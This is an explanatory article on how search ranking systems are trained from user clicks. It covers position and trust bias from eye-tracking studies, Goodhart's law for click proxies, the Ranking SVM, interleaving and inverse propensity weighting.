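# Setting a machine's goal from clicks: how search rankings learn from users, and what narrow and broad objectives do

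## What it means to give a ranking system a goal

When someone types a query, a search engine finds documents in a large collection, and its ranking system, or ranker, puts them in order. Similar programs order the posts in a social media feed, the films on a streaming service and the applicants for a job. These collections are too large for anyone to look through in full, so the order largely determines what people see.

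Engineers don't write the order of results by hand. They choose a quantity, called the objective, and a training procedure adjusts the ranker until its orderings do well on that quantity. The objective is the ranker's goal in the mechanical sense that training adjusts the ranker to increase it. It might be agreement with the judgements of paid experts, the number of clicks that results receive, or the time that people spend on a site. Clicks and other reactions cost almost nothing to collect, so users' behaviour often supplies part of the goal.

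### One query, from index to ordered list

Danny Sullivan, who was Google's public liaison for search, uses the query "carrot cake recipe" as an example in *How insights from people around the world make Google Search better* (2020). Much of the work of answering such a query happens before anyone types it. Google describes three stages: programs called crawlers download pages, indexing software analyses them and stores the results in a database, and a serving system answers queries from that database. Ranking happens in the last stage.

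Comparing the query closely with hundreds of billions of pages would take too long, so nearly all large systems work in two steps, which Xu, Mo and colleagues (2025) call "retrieve-then-rerank" in *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval*. First, a fast, rough method scans the whole index and returns several hundred or a few thousand candidates. One long-established method, BM25, scores a page by how often the query's words occur in it, with extra weight for rare words and a correction for the page's length. Then a slower, more accurate model, the reranker, scores only the candidates. A good recipe titled "spiced root vegetable loaf" may never reach the reranker, and *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) points out that reranking cannot recover a page that the first step missed.

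The reranker computes a single score for each candidate from a list of measurements, called features. These might include the BM25 score, the length of the page and the number of links that point to it. The reranker then sorts the candidates by score to produce the results page.

None of this settles what a high score ought to mean. Training does that. In the standard approach, learning to rank, engineers collect many pairs of a query and a page, attach a label to each pair, and adjust the model to make its average error small:

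$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} l\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the features of the $i$-th pair, $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the score that the model computes with its current settings $\theta$, and $y_i$ is the label. The function $l$ is a penalty that grows with the gap between score and label. Because only the order of the pages matters, other versions compare pages two at a time or as whole lists. Lowering this error means raising agreement with the labels, so $y$ and $l$ define the objective. In the textbook case the labels are human judgements, but the formula works equally well with clicks.

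The substitution can change the result. Suppose two pages compete for first place. Page A has a clear, tested recipe and a dull title; page B has a gorgeous photograph and vague instructions. Expert judges give A a 4 and B a 2. The log shows that 1,000 searchers saw each page in the same position, and that 60 of them clicked A while 90 clicked B. The usual summary of such counts is the click-through rate, which Google's *Clickthrough rate (CTR)* defines for advertisements and product listings as clicks divided by the number of times the item appeared: 5 clicks in 100 appearances make 5%. Page A's rate is 6% and page B's is 9%. A model trained on the judgements learns to put pages like A first, and a model trained on the clicks learns to put pages like B first, with the same pages and the same arithmetic. (The words "in the same position" matter, because of position bias: people click higher-placed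 results more, whatever their relevance.)

A ranker can also acquire an objective after training, when a company chooses which version to launch. Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* reports 719,326 search quality tests, 124,942 side-by-side comparisons, 16,871 live experiments on users and 4,781 launches in 2023. In the live experiments, Google measures what people click, how many queries they make, how many they abandon and how long they take to click. If a company launches only the changes that improve such measures, thousands of times a year, the ranker will gradually become optimized for them even if no training formula includes them.

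### Raters and behaviour logs

Labels come mainly from two sources. A company can ask people for their judgement, which gives explicit feedback, or draw conclusions from what they do, which gives implicit feedback. *Query Chains*, a paper on learning to rank from search logs, notes that few users will spend the extra time to give explicit feedback.

Companies pay people to rate search results. Google has about 16,000 human raters, employed by outside vendors, according to its *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023). They rate how well a page achieves its purpose (Page Quality) and how useful a result is for a particular query (Needs Met). If someone in Anaheim, California, searches for "batman", a page about the Turkish city of Batman gets the lowest Needs Met rating, because almost nobody there wants it. For a carrot cake query, Sullivan describes a rater who checks whether the instructions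 are easy to follow and then looks up whether the author has any cooking credentials, which very few people looking for a cake recipe do. Ratings can therefore reflect qualities that an ordinary user would miss, but they take a lot of labour to produce.

*Learning from User Interactions with Rankings* (2020), a thesis on alternatives to expert labelling, lists several limits of labelling besides the labour it takes. Labels become outdated as people's idea of relevance changes. An engineer who wants to improve email search cannot ethically show private messages to a stranger. No outside expert can judge what suits one person's taste in films. Experts also often disagree with the users they represent.

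Behaviour logs avoid most of this, and they are very large. The Chinese search company Baidu released a public dataset with more than 1.2 billion search sessions and expert judgements for only 7,008 queries. But each session contains very little information. In a sample that Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) cleaned and analysed in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, the average session showed about eight results and drew 0.69 clicks, a click-through rate of roughly 8.4%. More than half of the sessions had no clicks.

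Clicks are ambiguous. *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (2026), which uses the same Baidu data, does not treat a click as the user's final choice, because people often have to open a result to learn whether it helps. If someone opens three recipes and bakes from the third, counting clicks alone gives all three pages equal credit.

Ratings and clicks can also lead a ranker to different results. Hager and colleagues tested methods that correct click data for position bias, and found that they reliably improved click predictions but did not consistently improve the ranking as experts judged it. That may be because the corrections are imperfect, or because experts and users value different things. The experiment does not show which explanation is right.

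Language models now offer a third source of labels. In *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?*, Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025) used an open-weight model to grade about 2.6 million query–page pairs. When the model was given whole result lists, this took 7.6 hours on eight graphics processors. Rankers trained on clicks did better on frequent queries, while those trained on the model's labels did better on less frequent ones. The researchers plausibly suggest that most candidates for a popular query are already on topic, and clicks help to sort them by authority and quality, which may not be evident to a language model from the text. A rare query has too few clicks to learn much from. Combining both sources, weighted by how common the query was, gave the best results.

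### Proxies and Goodhart's law

The person with the carrots wants a good cake without much searching. Labels such as ratings and clicks are proxies for that, meaning measurable stand-ins. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, distinguish the ideal specification (what the designers want), the design specification (the proxy they write down) and the revealed specification (what the system turns out to do).

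Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Clicks may track usefulness fairly well until a ranking system starts rewarding them, and less well after that.

This can happen in several ways. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises four that the researchers David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant set out, and each has a plausible version in search:

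- **Regressional:** proxy and goal never match exactly, so the most-clicked pages owe part of their lead to luck.
- **Extremal:** the relationship changes at the far end of the scale. A somewhat more inviting title may go with a better page, while the most inviting title on the web probably does not.
- **Causal:** the proxy does not bring about the goal. A livelier title raises clicks and leaves the recipe as it was.
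- **Adversarial:** people who profit from a high rank game the proxy.

Pushing a proxy further does not always harm the true goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study a proxy $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the true goal and $\xi$ is the discrepancy. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of $\xi$, or how often very large discrepancies occur. In the weak form of Goodhart's law, pushing the proxy further does not improve the goal, and in the strong form it makes the goal worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a benign form, in which the goal keeps rising even though the proxy loses its correlation with it among the top scorers.

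Majka and El-Mhamdi give a formula for bell-shaped distributions. Suppose usefulness has a variance of 4 and the discrepancy an independent variance of 1. Pages whose proxy score exceeds some high threshold $m$ then have an average usefulness of about $0.8m$, so a higher threshold still selects better pages. This may not hold when the discrepancy has heavy tails. If a sensational title can multiply clicks by a hundred while no recipe is a hundred times more useful than its rivals, the pages with the most clicks will mostly be the ones with sensational titles. They also construct a case in which large discrepancies occur with low values of the goal, and strongly optimizing the proxy drives the goal to its minimum. Finding out which case fits a given click log requires measurement, and they list measuring such tails in real applications as future work.

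### Two meanings of "narrow"

Writers often blame bad proxies on a goal that was too narrow, but they use "narrow" in two ways. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) describe a developer who builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network and is dismayed when political polarisation rises. They call this "an excessively narrow goal". Earlier in the paper, they list ranking search results and recommending films among the "fairly narrow tasks" that people hand to AI. Rudner and Toner use the word in this second way when they argue that, until methods improve, machine learning suits only "narrow, tightly prescribed settings".

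A goal can be narrow because it covers few of the things people value, as in the complaint about engagement, or because it allows few ways of achieving it, as in the remarks about tasks. "Maximise engagement" is narrow in the first sense, since it covers only activity. It is very broad in the second, because better posts, angrier posts and more frequent notifications can all raise engagement.

From here on, *narrow* and *broad* refer only to the means of raising an objective. A narrow objective rewards a single, immediate, well-defined response, such as a click on this result for this query. A broad objective rewards an open-ended or long-run outcome that many different means can raise. *Coverage* is how much of what people care about the objective counts. Breadth and coverage vary separately. A broad objective could have wide coverage, for example, if it rewarded people's satisfaction with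 life as a whole, which is a standard survey question. *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, a guest post published by Partnership on AI, discusses that question as a possible guide for AI products.

| Objective | Means it permits | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A click on this result for this query | Few (narrow) | Poor: counts only whether the result attracted a click |
| A rater's judgement of this page for this query | Few (narrow) | Better: includes accuracy and trustworthiness |
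| Total engagement | Many (broad) | Poor: counts only activity |
| Users' satisfaction with life as a whole | Many (broad) | Wide, but hard to measure and to attribute to a ranker |

A goal's breadth is a matter of degree, and it depends on the system as well as the goal's wording. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) uses a related term, underspecification, for the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal without concrete instructions on how to do so. A ranker that can only reorder ten links has few ways to raise engagement, however open-ended its objective. If it also controlled headlines and notifications, it would have many more ways to pursue the same objective.

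The claim to test is that narrow goals limit what a system learns, while broad goals produce side effects such as manipulated content and stereotyped results. The economics of delegation gives some initial reason to believe it. As Korinek and Balwit explain, anyone who delegates a task must give the agent enough freedom to use its greater knowledge or skill, and that freedom causes problems when the agent's goal is wrong.

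Engagement, the standard example, is a broad objective with poor coverage, meaning that it leaves out much of what people value. We therefore can't tell from the harm it does whether breadth or poor coverage is responsible. Cases that separate the two are more informative. If a narrow click objective fills the results with misleading titles, an objective can have side effects without being broad. If a broad objective works well once it counts more of what people value, breadth alone isn't enough to cause side effects, and the remedy would be better coverage.

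## What a click tells and what it hides

Before a ranker can learn from clicks, someone has to decide what a click means. The simplest interpretation is that a clicked page is relevant to the search. If that were right, a better ranking would get clicks nearer the top, and engineers could compare search methods by the average position of the clicks.

That comparison failed in an early test. *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (Joachims, 2002) reports data from LASER, a search engine for the web pages of Carnegie Mellon University's School of Computer Science. LASER used three ranking methods that people judged to differ substantially in quality. Over about 1,400 queries, the average click positions were 6.26, 6.18 and 6.04, each with a margin of error of about 1, so they did not distinguish the methods. Joachims's explanation is that people look through only the first few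 links, perhaps ten, and click the most promising of those, however good or bad they are. They don't see a much better page further down, so it gets no clicks.

### Watching people read a results page

A click log does not record what people looked at, so Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked the eyes of 34 Cornell undergraduates as they used Google to answer ten questions. *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005) reports the study, and *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (2007) gives a fuller account. Five questions asked for a particular page, such as the route map for Greyhound buses, and five asked for a fact, such as who discovered the first modern antibiotic. The students chose their own queries and links, while a server between them and Google logged the session and removed the advertisements. The eye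 tracker produced usable data for 29 of them. A result counted as viewed if the student's gaze settled at least once on its snippet, meaning the title, extract and web address on the results page.

The students mostly read from the top down. They looked at the first two results almost immediately and about equally often. They looked less often at results from the third onwards, and less still after about the sixth, where they had to scroll. Before clicking the third result, they had looked at the second 83% of the time and the first 74% of the time, but the sixth only 9% of the time. A click on the third result is therefore decent evidence that the student preferred it to the two above, but almost no evidence about the results at the bottom of the page.

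The students looked at the first and second results about equally, but they clicked on the first far more often. Google may usually have put the better page first, or the students may have favoured the first result because of its position.

### Changing the order in secret

To find out, the researchers recruited 22 more students and secretly altered what some of them saw. One group got Google's normal order, another got the top two results swapped, and a third got the whole list reversed. When asked afterwards, none of the students had suspected anything. Usable eye-tracking data came from only 16 of them, five or six per group. Separate judges compared the snippets for relevance, and the researchers then counted clicks on the top two results:

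| Order shown | Result the judges preferred | Clicks on the first only | Clicks on the second only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | First | 19 | 1 |
| Normal | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
| Swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |

If position made no difference, students would choose the more relevant result equally often wherever it appeared. In the normal order, they chose it 19 times out of 20 when it came first and 2 times out of 7 when it came second. In the swapped order, the figures were 15 out of 16 and 7 out of 17. The counts are small, but a gap this large would arise by chance only about 3 times in 1,000 in either group.

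The 2005 paper calls this trust bias and concludes that users have substantial trust in the engine's judgement of relevance. The 2007 paper more cautiously concludes that position influences clicks, and offers trust as a conjecture about the reason. That caution seems warranted, because in the first phase students had looked at the second result before only 57% of their clicks on the first. In the other cases they may have trusted Google, or they may have taken the first result that looked good enough.

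Relevance still affected clicks. Reversing the list moved the average position of a clicked result down from 2.66 to 4.03 and reduced clicks per query from 0.80 to 0.64. The students also chose less relevant results. On the judges' ordering, where 1 is the most relevant, the average clicked result went from 2.10 to 2.45. Joachims and colleagues call this quality-of-context bias. For example, people can click a mediocre recipe when the others are bad that they would not click if the others were good.

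Extra effort did not make up for a poor ranking. Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, in *In Google we trust*, found that students examined degraded rankings more closely but did worse with them. Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, found that people searched longer and found the result they wanted less often when it was low on the page.

The strength of the bias probably varies between groups of people. Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, repeated the design in 2016 with 25 German students. Position again had more influence than relevance on where they looked. Both affected what they clicked, but this time relevance had a much stronger effect. When the list was reversed, about half the participants still clicked Google's top result, now at the bottom. Most of these students were taking library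 and information courses, so they may have been unusually careful searchers. They also rated the results themselves after each task, and people may think better of a result they have just chosen.

### Being seen and being attractive

A common way to handle position bias is to split a click into two steps. First the searcher has to see the result, and then the result has to appeal to them. The examination model multiplies the two probabilities:

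$$P(\text{click}) = P(\text{seen}) \times P(\text{attractive once seen})$$

In the simplest version, the first factor depends only on the position and the second only on the result. Take a new pair of pages, again called A and B, with made-up numbers:

| Page | Rank | Chance of being seen | Appeal once seen | Clicks per 1,000 showings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 90% | 0.3 | 270 |
| B | 2 | 30% | 0.5 | 150 |

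Suppose page A is ranked above page B. Of 1,000 searchers, 900 see A and 30% of those click it, for 270 clicks. Only 300 see B, but half of them click it, for 150 clicks. A's click-through rate is 27% and B's is 15%, although B appeals more to the people who see it. If the order were reversed, B would get 450 clicks and A would get 90.

A ranker trained on the raw counts would keep A on top, where it would go on collecting more clicks. If engineers know how often people see each position, they can correct for it, and the next section explains how. (The 30% is deliberately low. The Cornell students looked at the second result nearly as often as the first, so a gap this wide is more likely between results further apart.)

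The model assumes that once someone has seen a result, its attractiveness doesn't depend on its rank or on the results around it. The Cornell experiment contradicts both assumptions. The students looked at the top two results about equally, so under the model, nearly all of the difference in clicks would come from the pages' appeal, when part of it came from their order. Correcting only for whether people saw a result would therefore leave trust bias in the data, and its effect would be mistaken for the pages' merit.

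### What happens after the click

In this model, appeal describes the snippet, because the searcher has not yet read the page. An appealing snippet can lead to an unhelpful page, as with the recipe that has a gorgeous photograph and vague instructions. Joachims and colleagues checked how often this happened by having judges rate the full pages as well as the snippets. For most of their ways of inferring preferences from clicks, the inferred preferences agreed with the page ratings about 3 percentage points less often than with the snippet ratings, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. Schultheiß and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between their students' ratings of snippets and of pages.

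So the snippets in these studies were fairly reliable guides to the pages. But the tasks were mostly simple lookups, such as finding a chef's homepage, and publishers have little reason to write sensational titles for those. Clickbait is more of a risk where many publishers compete for the same readers.

A searcher misled by a snippet may return to the results and try another one. The Cornell study found weak evidence of this. When students clicked more than one result, the judges preferred the later choice to the earlier one in 47% of comparisons based on snippets and 64% of comparisons based on the pages themselves, though this difference was not statistically significant either. The researchers suggest that some students had opened a page with a misleadingly promising snippet, found the page unhelpful and then chosen a better one. A quick return can also be a good sign, since someone who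 wants a shop's opening hours may need only a few seconds to find them.

Dwell time, the time someone spends on a page, is hard to interpret for the same reason. Joachims and colleagues review earlier studies, which had mixed results. Reading time indicated interest in news stories, but Kelly and Belkin (2004) found that it did not indicate relevance in search, because it varied so much between people and tasks. Fox and colleagues (2005) had more success when they combined reading time with other behaviour, including how the person left the page.

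Microsoft uses a similar combination to evaluate changes to its search engine. In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) count a short visit as a sign of failure when the person then keeps struggling, for example by rewording the query. A long time on an answer can mean either reading or difficulty, so they consider it together with scrolling and the next query.

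### Searches that end without a click

More than half of the Baidu sessions described earlier had no clicks. Some users in those sessions presumably gave up, while others may have found what they needed on the results page, which researchers call good abandonment.

The next query can help distinguish them. *Query Chains* looked at cases in which someone clicked nothing, ran another query for the same purpose and then clicked a result. Judges preferred that result to the top two from the first query about 85% of the time, nearly as often as two judges agreed with each other (86%). So when someone clicks nothing and then searches again successfully, that is good evidence that the first results were poor.

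If the person stops without clicking, there is less evidence of whether the search succeeded. Hwang and colleagues asked trained judges to watch recordings of whole search sessions and decide whether each query had succeeded. The judges decided that 53.2% of the 1,895 queries without a click had succeeded, and that 6.5% of the 5,009 queries with a click had failed. The sample overrepresented difficult sessions, so these are not the rates for ordinary searches, and the judges inferred success without asking the searchers. By their judgments, a rule that equated clicks with success would have misclassified 1,333 of the 6,904 queries, or about one in five. The researchers' own model, which uses scrolling, timing and rewording, reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.68 on the queries without a click, where guessing would give 0.5.

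AI-written answers make this problem much more common. In 2024, Google began placing summaries called AI Overviews at the top of many results pages. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) studied the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the overview on only about 1% of visits. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for query length, phrasing and individual habits, but the queries that trigger overviews could differ in other ways. The researchers collected the results pages in April, so some overviews may have changed since people searched.

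*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) gives firmer evidence of cause, from an experiment in which volunteers installed a browser extension that hid the overviews for a randomly chosen group. Over 95% of participants noticed no change or were unsure. On queries that triggered an overview, people who could see it made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, against 0.61 among those for whom it was hidden. The share of searches with no such click was 72% in the first group and 54% in the second. On queries that triggered no overview, the two groups behaved similarly. The overviews therefore cut clicks by 38% on the queries that triggered them, though the websites had not changed, and a ranker that learns from clicks would need to avoid treating that drop as a fall in quality.

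The two groups reported equally good search experiences at the end of the experiment, so fewer clicks evidently did not mean that users were less satisfied. But a general survey after two weeks would not show whether people had believed wrong answers that they might have corrected by clicking.

Eye tracking shows where some of users' attention goes. In *An Eye Tracking Study*, Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people in Melbourne ten tasks on simulated Google pages. On average, participants looked at the overview for 27.3 seconds and at all ten links together for 14.8 seconds, although the links contained 2.8 times as many words. Higher links still received more clicks than lower ones. The simulation left out the source links inside the overviews, so the study cannot show how people would have divided their attention if those links had been there. A place at the top of the page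 may not be enough to attract attention. The paper cites earlier work in which the first ordinary result drew more attention than the advertisements above it.

These effects matter when a company decides which ranker to launch. In one Microsoft experiment that Hwang and colleagues describe, a new ranking model improved the click measures, but the estimated number of searches satisfied without a click (good abandonment) fell, and the model brought no significant gain overall. In another, a change to the ranking weights lowered a click measure while good abandonment improved. Clicks alone would have made the first change look like a clear success and the second like a failure, because these narrow measures did not count answers that people could read without clicking.

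## Turning click logs into a training target

Raw click counts reflect both a page's merit and its position in the results, so engineers have to separate the two before training a ranker on clicks. The earliest successful method used only the comparisons between results that a click supports fairly directly, without trying to estimate what people had seen.

### Preferences from skipped results

In the 2002 paper that reported the LASER data, Joachims gives the example of someone who searches for "support vector machine" and clicks links 1, 3 and 7. If this person read from the top down, they saw link 2 and skipped it before clicking link 3, so they probably preferred link 3 to link 2. By the same reasoning, they probably preferred link 7 to links 2, 4, 5 and 6. The three clicks therefore give five preferences. These preferences don't show whether any clicked page is good, and the click on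 link 1 gives no preference because no link was above it.

The Cornell eye-tracking results support the assumption about reading order, and the preferences also matched human judgments fairly well. In *Query Chains*, human judges agreed with 78.2% of them, somewhat less often than they agreed with each other.

Joachims trained a ranker on these preferences with a method called the Ranking SVM, after the support vector machine, a standard learning algorithm. Each page's score is a weighted sum of its features. Write $\Phi(q,d)$ for the features of page $d$ given query $q$, and $w$ for the weights that training adjusts. The preference for link 3 over link 2 becomes a constraint on their scores:

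$$w\cdot\Phi(q,d_3)\;\ge\; w\cdot\Phi(q,d_2) + 1 - \xi_{3,2}$$

In words, link 3 should outscore link 2 by at least 1, and $\xi_{3,2}$, which cannot be negative, is the amount by which it falls short. If link 3 scores 2.4 and link 2 scores 1.9, the shortfall is 0.5. If link 2 has the higher score, the shortfall is more than 1. Training then looks for the weights that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w\cdot w \;+\; C\sum \xi$$

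where the sum runs over all the preferences from all the queries. Every pair in the wrong order adds more than 1 to the sum, so a small sum guarantees few wrong pairs. (Minimising the number of wrong pairs directly would take far too much computation.) The first term keeps the weights small, which makes the ranker less likely to fit accidents in the log, and the constant $C$ sets the balance between the two terms.

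### Striver and the merged list

To test the method, Joachims built Striver, a search engine that sent each query to Google, MSNSearch, Excite, AltaVista and Hotbot and re-ranked the combined results. Its features included each engine's ranking of the page, how well the query matched the page's title and address, and the site the page came from. The first test used 112 of Joachims's own queries from October 2001. As the number of training queries grew, the ranker's error rate on preferences from the remaining queries fell to about 10%, well below the rates for Google and MSNSearch. The ranker could evidently learn a pattern from clicks, though all the clicks in this test came from one person.

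About 20 researchers and students at the University of Dortmund then used Striver, and their clicks on 260 queries became the training data for a second ranker. Joachims compared this ranker with Google by merging their result lists into one, a technique known as interleaving. At any depth in the merged list, the numbers of top results from each ranking differ by at most one, so neither ranking benefits from position, and users can't tell which ranking a link came from.

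Suppose someone clicks links 1, 3 and 7 in a merged list. By link 7, they have passed the top four results of both rankings. If all three clicked pages are in ranking A's top four and only one is in ranking B's, A wins that query. A page that is in both top fours counts for both rankings. *Query Chains* later used the same technique and chose at random which ranking went first.

Users clicked more of the learned ranking's results than Google's on 29 of 88 queries, and fewer on 13. Another 27 queries were ties, and 19 had no clicks. The learned ranking's lead over Google was statistically significant. It also beat MSNSearch, 18 queries to 4, and a simple merger of the five engines, 21 to 9.

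The trial was small, and the ranker relied partly on Google's results, giving one of its largest weights to pages in Google's top ten. Other weights suited these users. For example, the ranker favoured pages from CiteSeer, an index of scientific papers, which would be a poor rule for people looking for recipes.

### Avoiding an upside-down ranking

Preferences from skipped results always place a lower result above a higher one, so a ranker could satisfy them all by reversing the list. To guard against this, Joachims added 50 artificial preferences for each clicked page, each placing that page above a randomly chosen candidate. *Query Chains* used a firmer safeguard, requiring that a higher place in the original ranking always add something to a page's score. Overturning the original order therefore took a good deal of evidence.

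*Query Chains* also drew preferences from successive queries. Some visitors to Cornell University Library's website searched for "Lexis Nexus" before correcting it to "Lexis Nexis". Someone who clicks a result after the correction would presumably have liked to see it in the first search. The ranker had a separate feature for each pair of query word and page, so it could learn to return a page that did not contain the word typed.

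The researchers trained it on 9,949 queries from the library's site and tested it by interleaving. Users preferred the new ranking on 32% of queries and the original on 20%. In a second comparison, against a ranker trained without the links between queries, they preferred the new ranking on 17% of queries and the other on 13%. Clicks could therefore provide information that matching words could not, though the second comparison showed no difference on 70% of queries.

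### Modelling what people saw

The rule about skipped results assumes that people saw everything above a click, and it makes no use of the results below. Click models assign probabilities instead. The simplest is the examination model, which researchers usually call the position-based model. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *CLAX*, describe several alternatives:

- **Cascade model:** people read downwards, click the first relevant result and stop. It cannot explain more than one click on a page.
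- **User browsing model:** the chance of seeing a result depends on its rank and on the position of the last click.
- **Dynamic Bayesian network:** a result may attract a click and then fail to satisfy the person, who continues down the list.

If someone clicks links 1, 3 and 7 and then leaves, the position-based model treats all three clicks as signs of appeal. The dynamic Bayesian network instead treats links 1 and 3 as attractive but unsatisfying, and link 7 as possibly what the person wanted. It therefore captures a little more of what people care about, provided that people leave because they found what they wanted.

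To fit any of these models, engineers have to estimate how many people saw each result. In the two-page example, 150 of 1,000 searchers clicked page B when it was in second place. Engineers might start by guessing that 30% of people see the second result and that B appeals to half of those who see it. Under this guess, 700 people didn't see B and 150 saw it but didn't click, so each of the 850 people who didn't click had about an 18% chance of having seen it. Expectation maximization makes this calculation for every result, uses the answers to revise the guesses about positions and pages, and repeats until the estimates barely change.

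Older software took three to 36 hours to fit such models to ten million sessions. The CLAX library adjusts all of a model's numbers directly by gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks. It took less than five minutes on the same amount of data, and about two hours on the full Baidu log of more than a billion sessions.

Estimating a separate appeal for each page requires seeing the same query many times, which doesn't happen with rare queries. Companies therefore often use a two-tower model, in which one neural network predicts relevance from a page's features and another predicts the effect of its position. During training, the model adds their outputs to predict clicks. Afterwards, the company ranks pages with the first network alone.

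### Weighting clicks by the chance of being seen

A model that fits clicks well may still rank results poorly. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) points out that a click model does not by itself give an unbiased estimate of how a new ranking would perform. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) address this in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* with inverse propensity weighting, which counts each click as one divided by the result's chance of being seen, called its propensity.

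The reason this works takes one line of algebra. Let $r$ be 1 if a page is relevant to the person searching and 0 if not. Let $o$ be 1 if the person sees the page, which happens with probability $p$, and 0 otherwise. Assume for now that people click exactly when they see a relevant page, so that a click is $c = o \times r$. The average value of a weighted click is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{c}{p}\right] = \frac{r}{p}\,\mathbb{E}[o] = \frac{r}{p}\times p = r$$

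A relevant page in a poor position gets a click only a fraction $p$ of the time, but each click counts $1/p$ times, and the two effects cancel. In the two-page example, A had a click-through rate of 27% and a 90% chance of being seen, while B had 15% and 30%:

$$\frac{0.27}{0.9} = 0.3 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.15}{0.3} = 0.5$$

Each click on A counts as about 1.11 clicks and each click on B as about 3.33, so A's 270 clicks become 300 and B's 150 become 500. A ranker trained on the weighted clicks learns to put B first.

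The same weights can evaluate an order that nobody has seen. If the goal is to put relevant pages near the top, a natural measure is the sum of their ranks, where lower is better. Engineers estimate it for a proposed order by taking every clicked page, dividing its new rank by its old chance of being seen, and adding up the results:

$$\hat{\Delta}(\text{new order}) = \sum_{\text{clicked } d} \frac{\text{rank of } d \text{ in the new order}}{p_d}$$

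By the algebra above, this equals the true sum on average. Unclicked results don't enter the formula, so nobody has to decide whether people rejected them or never saw them. Queries don't have to repeat either, because each click has its own weight. The training method built on this formula is a Ranking SVM. It trains the clicked page to outscore every other candidate, including those below it, and weights each shortfall by $1/p$. Including the candidates below the click removes the incentive to reverse the list.

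The derivation works only if every relevant page has some chance of being seen, because no weight can recover clicks on a page that the engine never shows. Exploration addresses this. The derivation still works if people sometimes click by mistake, as long as they click relevant results more often than irrelevant ones and do so at the same rates in every position. Trust bias breaks that last condition, so engineers would need a model in which how likely people are to click a result they have seen also depends on its rank.

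The weighting also leaves the goal unchanged, making a narrow objective more accurate but no broader. B's corrected score of 0.5 still measures how appealing its snippet is, and a sensational title that got clicks from half of the people who saw it would also score 0.5.

### Simulated clicks and a live test

Joachims and colleagues first tried the method on clicks simulated from human ratings, with about a third of the clicks on irrelevant pages. As the click data grew, the weighted ranker approached the quality of one trained on the complete human ratings. A ranker trained on unweighted clicks hardly improved, because more data reduces random error but not bias. The simulated users behaved as the method assumes, so the result mainly confirms the mathematics.

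They then ran a live test on a search engine for scientific articles, training the weighted ranker on about 7,200 clicks collected over 21 days. In an interleaved comparison, it beat the engine's hand-tuned ranker on 87 queries and lost on 48, with 83 ties. Against a ranker trained on the same clicks without weights, it won 95 and lost 60, with 102 ties. Both differences were statistically significant, so the weights helped in practice, even with a crude model of attention and little data.

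### Getting the weights right

Engineers can run an experiment to estimate how often people see each rank. In the live test, Joachims and colleagues spent a week swapping the top result with one from a randomly chosen rank, down to the 21st. If a page gets 40 clicks per 1,000 showings in first place and 10 in fifth, people presumably see fifth place a quarter as often as first. Only these ratios matter, because doubling every weight leaves the order unchanged. The swaps make some people's results worse, but much less than shuffling the whole list would.

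Other methods avoid deliberate swaps. One uses pages that have appeared at several ranks, perhaps because the company was testing two rankers at once. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation* (2018) introduced the dual learning algorithm, which estimates relevance and position effects together, using each estimate to correct the other.

That approach can go wrong with real clicks. *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) reports that on Baidu's data, the estimated chance of a result being seen did not fall at lower positions, even though it should have. The researchers suspected other influences, such as how the results looked and invalid clicks. They instead used fixed weights based on click ratios, rising from 1 for first place to 2.51 for tenth.

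*Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) reports simulated click-through rates of 42.3% in first place and 3.9% in tenth, and describes them as very close to Baidu's real ones. If position explained that entire drop, a click in tenth place should count almost 11 times as much as one in first. Some of the drop must come from better pages being ranked higher, so the right weight is probably smaller. The ranker's training depends on this weight, but it is hard to say how much smaller it should be.

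Underestimating the chance that people see a result does more damage than overestimating it. *Model-based Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2022) shows that the error for a relevant page is proportional to $(p - \hat p)/\hat p$, where $p$ is the true chance that people see it and $\hat p$ is the estimate. If people see a result 30% of the time and engineers assume 15%, its clicks count twice as much as they should. If engineers assume 60%, its clicks count half as much as they should, which is still closer to the truth than an unweighted count. Joachims and colleagues found the same asymmetry in their simulations, where overestimating small chances did little harm but underestimating them could do a lot.

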